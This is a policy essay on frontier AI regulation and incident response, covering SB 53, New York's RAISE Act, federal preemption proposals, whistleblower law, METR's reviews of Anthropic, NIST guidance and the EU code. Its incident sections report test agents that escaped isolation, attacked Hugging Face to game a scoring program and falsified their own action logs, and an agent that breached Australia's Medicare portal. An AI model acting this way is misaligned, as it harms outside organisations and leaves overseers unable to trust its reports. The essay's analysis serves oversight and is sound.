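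There is some evidence that companies have weakened their commitments, but no evidence that the law caused this. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, the second month SB 53 was in force, and blamed competition. Before the law took effect, Stelling and colleagues had already found companies weakening their commitments, often without explanation.

If a company weakens its plan, SB 53 requires it to publish the change and justify it. This should help outsiders tell a sensible revision from one made under pressure, which Stelling and colleagues say they can't do. It may also embarrass the company in front of researchers it wants to hire. But a company that is willing to be embarrassed can still weaken its plan. A required minimum would be better, and New York's regulator could move towards one by insisting on detail.

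A related worry is that companies will produce documents without making their systems safer. A company can comply with SB 53 by accurately describing poor protections, and the law had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even OpenAI now thinks disclosure is not enough. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that in August the company, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to better secure the whole development process.

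The attack is a good argument for requiring more than disclosure, but it does little to justify dropping disclosure. The state's case depends on comparing OpenAI's assurances with its conduct, which would be harder if the company had never had to describe its precautions. Legislators who want to require monitoring also need to know what companies already do. Annual audits by an independent firm, which OpenAI supports, would help both the state and legislators because the auditor would check whether a company does what its documents describe.

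### Small companies and different states

SB 53 spares most small companies. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model is very unlikely to come near the law's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. A frontier developer below the law's revenue threshold has to publish only basic facts about each release, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law doesn't allow fines against developers of that size for breaking the publication rules.

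The objection is stronger against the additions OpenAI wants. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that constant monitoring and extra safety staff could create a "moat" around established firms if the rules were extended to smaller ones. OpenAI says its own new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary. Legislators could address much of his concern by applying any new duties only to companies above the current revenue threshold.

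Because of that threshold, however, a company with little revenue has to tell the public almost nothing about its risks, even if its model is very dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day need a separate law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions.

New York avoided most conflicts with California's law by copying it. A company can use the same framework in both states if it is detailed enough for New York, and one model report will satisfy both. The company will have extra forms to file in New York, but no duty there seems to require anything that California forbids. Other states may be less careful. OpenAI says that Illinois's frontier safety measure, SB 315, shares the same core requirements, but a company could eventually face a dozen slightly different definitions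 of a material change. California's legislators evidently wanted a single set of rules, because SB 53 overrides any rule on the subject that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025.

### Federal bills and the override of state laws

President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. In December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, he issued an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" to challenge state laws he considered burdensome, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might therefore challenge New York's act. But a president can't repeal a state law by order. A court has to strike it down, or Congress has to override it (preemption).

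On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also write some existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

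GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the override as limited to state laws on "development", which would probably include both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The government could learn more from twice-yearly audits than from either state law, since an auditor can check claims that a reader has to take on trust. The public might not learn as much, because if only officials see the audit reports, outsiders can't use them to compare companies' promises with their conduct.

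Two days before that draft appeared, OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It proposes that Congress take the Californian, New York and Illinois measures as a starting point and add annual independent audits. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to test the most capable models before their release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. That would be a big change, since results for American models are now kept secret. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks, while states would keep control of matters such as protecting children.

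In September, the Senate's negotiators went further with a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It too would override state AI laws. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would override some of them. McDaniel (2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but thought the process might not be quick. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 remains in force and New York's act is due to start within weeks.

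The case for letting federal law override state laws is that frontier models are sold everywhere and the worst risks cross state lines. A single federal report would be easier for companies to write than several state ones, and easier for readers to compare across companies. Federal agencies also have expertise in weapons that no state can match. The case against is that states acted while Congress was still debating, and that they can try different approaches, as New York has with its rule-writing office. If a federal law overrode state laws and then became outdated, states could not fill the gap.

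Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states require more, though companies would dislike having several regulators. Overriding state laws is much easier to defend if the federal duties are at least as strong as the ones they replace and the public can still read what companies disclose. If Congress overrode the state laws before federal rules were ready, companies' frameworks would go back to being voluntary promises. Congress could avoid that by keeping the state duties in force until the federal ones begin.

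## Incident reports, whistleblowers and independent checks

A company's framework describes what it plans to do, and its model reports describe the tests it ran, but someone who reads both can still know nothing about an accident the company kept quiet. If the figures in California's complaint against OpenAI are right, the company had made public only 27 of more than 80 losses of control (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Officials can learn about unpublished cases if the law makes companies report them, if employees can safely speak up, or if outsiders get enough access to check.

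### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it in about five days. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July.

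Many of the agents had a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they looked for a way to cheat the scoring program. Hugging Face thought the agents broke in to get the answers. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scoring worked. Their account is probably better, since they could read the agents' written reasoning.

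The damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other models, datasets or software that its customers use. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, which is more worrying for anyone who has to investigate such an incident. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records they evaluated. A company that relies on its logs to report an incident may therefore misreport it in good faith.

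*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) dates OpenAI's public announcement to 21 July, ten days after the attack began. A detailed technical report followed on 26 August.

### What companies must report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

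- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

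New York's RAISE Act uses the same list with a shorter deadline. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
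|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four kinds of incident above | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Who hears | Office of Emergency Services | The new AI office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
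| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, as in California | 2 days for critical infrastructure |

Under the European code, companies should also provide updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its end. This schedule suits incidents like the one in July, which OpenAI was still investigating weeks later.

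### Would these duties have brought earlier notice?

Nobody died or was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so only the last of California's four categories could apply. The agents falsified records, and the exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing their hacking ability rather than trying to provoke deception. But OpenAI could argue that the agents falsified the records to fool a scoring program and not the staff responsible for safety, or that the episode didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identifies this as a general problem for American lawmakers, because serious incidents can happen in testing and training without posing an imminent catastrophic risk.

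Even if SB 53 did apply, its deadline was too long to make a difference. The attack began on 11 July, so a report would have been due on 26 July at the earliest, five days after OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report before that disclosure if OpenAI had known of the attack by 17 July, but the law was not yet in force. The European code would have done the same if OpenAI had known by 15 July. It is doubtful, though, that the European rules applied, because the AI Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market. One of the models in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, had by then reached only a small group of partners, and another was for OpenAI's internal use. The Commission's power to fine developers of such models began only in August.

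None of these deadlines would have let officials stop the attack. It lasted about 60 hours, less than New York's 72-hour deadline.

Australia's experience was worse. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

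The Medicare breach probably was not a critical safety incident under SB 53, because it caused no deaths or injuries. If it was, OpenAI would have had to send a confidential report to an emergency office in California, which had no duty to pass it on to Canberra. The European code's clause on cybersecurity breaches fits the facts better, but a report under it would have gone to Brussels. Australian privacy law requires an organisation to report a serious breach of the personal data it holds, but that does not help when the organisation hasn't noticed the breach.

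It seems none of these rules would clearly have led to earlier notice, because none requires a developer to notify an organisation harmed by the developer's model. That duty would be simple to write, and it would have helped in the Medicare case if OpenAI knew what its agent had done. If the company found out only in September, poor monitoring caused the delay, and a deadline that starts when the company discovers the harm could not have shortened it.

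Lawmakers could also widen the definition to include any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone was hurt. A count of 80 incidents at one leading developer suggests that trivial reports would not overwhelm officials for now, though the number of reports will grow as agents do more work. A half-page form would be enough for most cases, and officials could ask for more detail when they saw a pattern.

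Companies may also fear that a report will embarrass them or end up in a lawsuit. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI ever filed one about Hugging Face. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

### How California got its information

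California learned much of what it knows from the investigation that led to Bonta's lawsuit. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint as accusing OpenAI of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and set up a system for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. It also complained that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. The complaint is a better argument for requiring every developer to report incidents, which would also let officials see whether OpenAI's 80 are typical. Officials can't make that comparison now, and even the figure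 of 80 depends on what OpenAI counts as losing control.

The money at stake could be small. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If a court found 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would matter more. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices at issue.

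Congress had to ask for information as well. Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI a letter with 16 questions on 9 September, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He complained that the company "redacted many important details", Deccan Chronicle reports in *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. His subcommittee held a hearing on AI agent attacks three weeks after the letter. METR's president told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

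### Employees who speak up

An employee may know about an incident months before a senator asks about it, but most American whistleblower law protects people who report that their employer has broken a law. Suppose an engineer thinks her company tested a model too briefly to know whether it could escape supervision. No statute says how long such a test must last, so she would have nothing illegal to report, and the company might be able to fire her for telling the authorities. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out this gap in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Some general laws are broader, such as New York's labour law, which also protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it is illegal.

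Similarly, California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier AI developers who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. They can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the company punishing them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

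The main weakness is that these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the computers that agents run on might be the first to see an agent escape, but might not be covered. Contractors aren't covered either. Someone who knew about the Medicare breach would have struggled to connect it to a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. However, a report that OpenAI had misled the public about catastrophic risk could be protected.

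A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people and more subjects. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later sue for reinstatement and double back pay. CNAS urged Congress in November 2025 to pass stronger whistleblower protection. The bill does not appear to have become law, and IAPP thought in the autumn that any AI safety law had little chance of passing before the midterm elections.

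The European AI Office opened an encrypted channel in November 2025 through which people who work with developers of general-purpose models can report breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. EU whistleblower law has also protected them from retaliation since August 2026. Like ordinary American rules, the channel covers breaches of law. But the AI Act requires the most advanced developers to assess and reduce severe risks, so the engineer with doubts about a short test might have a breach to report. If she worked in San Francisco she could still use the channel, but European law would probably do little to protect her job.

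Companies reasonably worry that broad protection would let employees reveal trade secrets or dangerous details, or use a weak complaint to avoid dismissal. SB 53 reduces both risks by protecting employees only when they have reasonable cause and report to managers or authorities. There seems little reason for the law to exclude engineers who maintain the computers. They would have to meet the same standard, and could report only to people with a duty to handle the information properly.

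### What METR could check at Anthropic

Whistleblowers report what they happen to see, but an independent evaluator can go through a company's whole argument and test the weak parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims the company did not intend. It claims that the models probably can't do much harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from less severe kinds.

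In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or on Anthropic's training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

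Why they agree matters more than the fact that they do. A model with bad aims and modest abilities does little damage, but developers are working to make their models more capable. METR's reassurance may therefore not hold for the next model, whereas a convincing case about safeguards or training might have held for longer.

Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers' conclusions stayed the same. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these persuaded the reviewers that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

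METR got much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. According to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. It agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

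Readers can check little of that work. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which may be sincere, since the subject was how to speed up AI research. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But the public must trust METR's reading of evidence that METR thought was open to several interpretations.

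There is some reason to extend that trust. In May, METR (2026) published its opinion that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. To its credit, Anthropic then gave METR more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from agents used inside AI companies. An evaluator that sees several companies can notice when one is unusually lax.

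The Hugging Face investigation had tighter limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. This was so much material that they had to hand most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, so they did not examine whether the company had responded well. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

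They also say that, while drafting, they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their findings, and they praise OpenAI for giving them more data whenever they pointed out a gap. But an investigator with a legal right of access would not have to worry about being invited back.

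METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs taught the model to misbehave, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's fixes address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one should come first to establish basic facts.

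### Researchers without an invitation

Most outside researchers test models through paid accounts that the company can close. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI switched off the system that would have banned the testers. A university researcher who sent the same prompts could lose their account halfway through a study, or face a legal threat for breaking the terms of service.

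The main legal danger for independent testers in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy was also written for security flaws, so it is less clear whether it covers someone who tests whether a chatbot will help make a poison. In 2024 the Library of Congress refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI models from the part of copyright law that bans breaking digital locks.

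*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, if they act in good faith and follow ordinary rules for disclosing flaws. Beers wants the government to provide legal protection. A statute would protect researchers better than a company's promise, because the company could not withdraw the protection after an embarrassing finding. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but its whistleblower protections cover only employees, not outside researchers.

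A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so any protection for researchers needs conditions. People can disagree about these conditions afterwards, as when Anthropic accused the startup Cathedral, which had tested it, of breaking its bug bounty rules. Congress could require researchers to take no more data than they need to prove a flaw, report it promptly and give the company time to repair it. Account closures are harder to regulate, because a company can't easily distinguish a study of dangerous prompts from a real attempt to get help. Researchers could register with the company or a public body such as CAISI before they start, but that would make tests of whether a safeguard works on strangers somewhat less realistic.

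### Who would lead in an emergency

No single American agency is in charge of all AI emergencies. Under the federal plan for major cyberattacks, the FBI leads the investigation, CISA helps the victims protect their systems, and the intelligence agencies work out who is responsible. If someone used a model to spread a disease, the Department of Health and Human Services would lead the medical response. This division makes sense for familiar kinds of harm, because a hospital needs the same help from CISA whether a person or an AI agent has broken into its network.

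But neither the FBI nor CISA is the obvious body to judge whether other copies of the model are about to do the same thing, or to decide whether the developer should pause training. CAISI knows the most about testing models, yet it has no power to give orders.

CISA ran two exercises with companies in 2024 in which participants talked through an invented AI security incident. The main public result was the playbook on what companies should report, so outsiders know little about how well the participants coped. The playbook relies on companies to volunteer information, so it is weakest when a company has something to hide or, as the state alleges of OpenAI in July, has missed the warning signs.

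The real incident was a harder test of these arrangements. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police, and several attorneys general took an interest. Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, wrote in an article quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that no government agency had "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Protect Democracy complained in its lawsuit that the federal review rules are secret, so companies and independent evaluators can't know whether officials test new models for this kind of escape, or whether Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws, accepts reports of such incidents.

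CNAS had anticipated much of this eight months before the attack. It proposed making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks across the government, and setting up a working group on AI and national security under the National Security Council and the White House science office. The group would plan for particular emergencies so that officials would not have to invent a policy during one. CNAS also wanted AI companies to help update CISA's playbooks. It called for regular exercises that include companies and non-profits, a process for reviewing incidents, and talks on emergency response with foreign governments, including hostile ones.

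Naming CAISI would settle whom an AI company should call first. But CAISI could not handle a fast attack alone, because it has no network defenders to send to a victim and no police powers. It would probably work best as the technical adviser to whichever agency already handles that type of harm, with the White House group settling disputes. Exercises could test this arrangement, particularly if they included a company that was slow to admit what had happened.

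Two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the July attack, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). An emergency power to shut down a model would be useful if an attack continued for weeks or a developer refused to act. It would not have helped against an attack that lasted 60 hours unless officials had heard about it within the first day or two. The power would need to come with a duty to report incidents within hours, and with officials who could tell a dangerous model from a false alarm. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June shows how much disruption a mistaken shutdown could cause.

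Review after an incident is cheaper and less risky than a kill switch, but the government recently gave up some of its ability to do it. Homeland Security's Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated major cyberattacks from 2022 and published its findings, though it had no power to compel evidence. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies.

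Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is a promising model. It can issue subpoenas but doesn't regulate airlines, and the law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to stay silent. Congress would have to decide whether to also bar an AI board's findings as evidence when a state such as California sues to change a company's conduct. Doing so would make companies more forthcoming with the board but deny the state the expert account of the facts that Bonta's office has struggled to get.

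## Public standards for managing AI risk

To judge whether a company was careless, an investigator has to compare its conduct with what a careful company would have done. Aviation and nuclear power have written standards that describe careful conduct, but public bodies are still working out what such standards should contain for frontier AI.

A best practice is whatever experts currently think works best. To turn one into a standard, a body with some authority writes a draft, asks for comments, revises the text and adopts a final version. Companies can often still ignore it, but this becomes harder once others rely on it. A government department might buy only from developers that follow the standard, or an insurer might charge other developers more. A judge might use it to decide whether a company was negligent, and a regulator might accept it as evidence of compliance.

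### The five components

In her CSET post, Beers takes her five components of a company risk framework from an early consensus among companies and experts.

- **Risk identification** means working out how a model could cause severe harm. Beers expects government expertise to help most with threats to national security.
- **Intolerable-risk thresholds** are the levels of danger a developer should not accept. She wants CAISI to be the authoritative source of guidance on them.
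- **Evaluation** means measuring what a model can do and how much risk it poses. CAISI already does this, and she wants it to have the money and staff to keep leading.
- **Mitigation** means reducing the risk. CAISI should follow the research and ideally do some of its own, so that it understands companies' decisions.
- **Governance** covers who in the company makes the decisions and who checks them. Beers thinks practices from other industries transfer well.

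Thresholds are probably the hardest of the five. An AI company can reasonably model its risk committee on a bank's, but no other industry offers a precedent for deciding how much help with a pathogen is too much.

### NIST's guide to misuse

The main American guidance on these subjects is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called AI 800-1. CAISI wrote it before it was renamed, mainly for the models' original developers. It is voluntary and covers only deliberate misuse, so a company could follow all of it and still have no plan for agents that break out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

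Under the guide's seven objectives, a developer should identify the risks, plan how to manage them, protect the model from theft, measure the risks, add safeguards before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how it did this.

Suppose a company is about to train a model that will probably be good at hacking. It would start by studying similar models already in use and writing "threat profiles". One profile might describe a criminal gang that wants to lock a hospital's computers for ransom, the tasks the gang would have to complete, and which of them the model could help with. The company would then estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm, counting only what the model adds to the tools the gang already has. Once the model is trained, the company could run inexpensive tests first, then slower, more precise ones if the results were worrying or unclear.

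NIST's advice on red teams is especially useful. It asks developers to compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a real attacker, and to make up for any shortfall, for example by giving the team more access to the model. Otherwise, developers might treat a week of testing by two employees as evidence of what a criminal gang could do in a year. NIST also advises developers to consider leaving a "margin of safety" in case the real risk is higher than their estimate, and a wider one if the harm would be severe or the estimate is uncertain.

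But the guide sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so each developer decides whether the remaining risk is within its own "risk tolerances". NIST also acknowledges that the methods are "still nascent" and that few techniques exist for checking whether safeguards would work in real conditions.

NIST published the first draft of its guidelines on managing misuse risk in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists them as still under consideration after the second round of comments closed on 15 March 2025. No final version appears to have followed. The reason may be partly political, since the second draft partly carried out President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked within days of the draft's release.

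There is little public evidence that companies use the guide. METR (2025) published a sample framework that any developer may copy, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice. A company that starts from this framework would follow European guidance more than American guidance.

### NIST's guide to benchmarks

CAISI's next guide, AI 800-2, covers only benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a computer can run and score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. CAISI wrote the guide mainly for technical staff who test models, but thinks it could also help people who buy them. This guide does not seem to have a final version either.

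The draft divides testing into three stages. Testers first decide what they want to learn and choose a benchmark that measures it. They then run the benchmark, check for bugs, and record settings such as the number of tries the model gets at each task. Finally, they estimate how uncertain the result is, share enough detail for others to check it, and claim no more than it supports.

The number of tries matters a great deal in tests for dangerous abilities. A model that completes a hacking task one time in ten will probably fail a single test, but an attacker who runs it 20 times has about an 88% chance of at least one success if the tries are independent.

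Researchers at Princeton University want the guide to pay more attention to this kind of variation. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. A reliable agent, in their sense, gives consistent results, copes with small changes in wording, can tell when it is likely to fail, and does little damage when it fails. They also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can make a model look overconfident when its answer was right.

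A hospital choosing an agent should care about all of this. But for severe risks, unreliability is not very reassuring, because an attacker can often discard failed attempts and use the one that worked.

The draft of AI 800-2 already has some influence abroad. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI testing bodies, published its own evaluation guide in July, which refers readers to AI 800-2 for more on testing agents. NIST (2026) also reports that early agreement among the network's members reflects the draft. In the United States, AI 800-2 is most likely to become a requirement through federal purchasing. CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, supports NIST evaluations at the purchasing stage, but there is no sign that sellers have to follow AI 800-2.

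### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms from such models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the working groups that drafted it, and developers, campaign groups and independent experts commented on successive drafts. For the last round, the chairs took comments through an online survey and held workshops with the developers, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

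The European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and the Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. Signing is voluntary and does not prove that a company complies with the Act, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

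A signatory writes a framework with measurable levels of risk for each main danger, including at least one level that its model has not reached. It must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest level they have reached. Before release, it assesses the model and adds a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something or users may get around the safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must reduce the risk and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict or withdraw it.

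The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a report on the model. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which officials can use to check whether the test was as hard as the company claims. For its most capable models, the company must usually update the report at least every six months.

Beers's five components make it easier to compare the chapter with NIST's guide to misuse.

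| Component | NIST's guide to misuse (draft) | European safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Describe who might misuse the model, how, and which steps it would help with | Work through listed types of risk and write scenarios for each; includes models that deceive or evade oversight |
| Thresholds | The company's own "risk tolerances" | Measurable levels, which the company sets and must justify |
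| Evaluation | Cheap tests first; red teams comparable to real attackers | State-of-the-art tests; in most cases, free access for outside evaluators after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards |
| Mitigation | Safeguards in proportion to the risk; consider delaying or limiting release if they fall short | No release unless the company finds the risk acceptable, with a safety margin |
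| Governance | Clear responsibility for incidents; public reports | Responsibilities at every level, for example a risk chief who does not also run products; reports to the AI Office |

The chapter also protects outside evaluators better than most American rules do. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who meet certain conditions, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

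The main weakness of Samwald and colleagues' chapter is that each company still chooses its own risk levels and decides what is acceptable. The chapter defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as best, so a weak test could count as best practice if every developer used it. The chapter partly makes up for this by requiring the "state of the art" in many places and by letting officials see the company's reasoning. The public sees less, because signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

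### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could deal with developers only informally until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information and impose penalties. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They covered security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most capable models received extra questions about their duties on systemic risk. His firm represents developers in Europe, and he had found the office very cooperative until then.

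The Commission then took a harder line over incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 9 October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

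In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the questions, which include how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Under the code, a report on a serious incident should already describe the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. Either the companies' reports were incomplete, or the companies did not think the code required reports on all of these incidents. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the attacks.

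As of 6 December, the European Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

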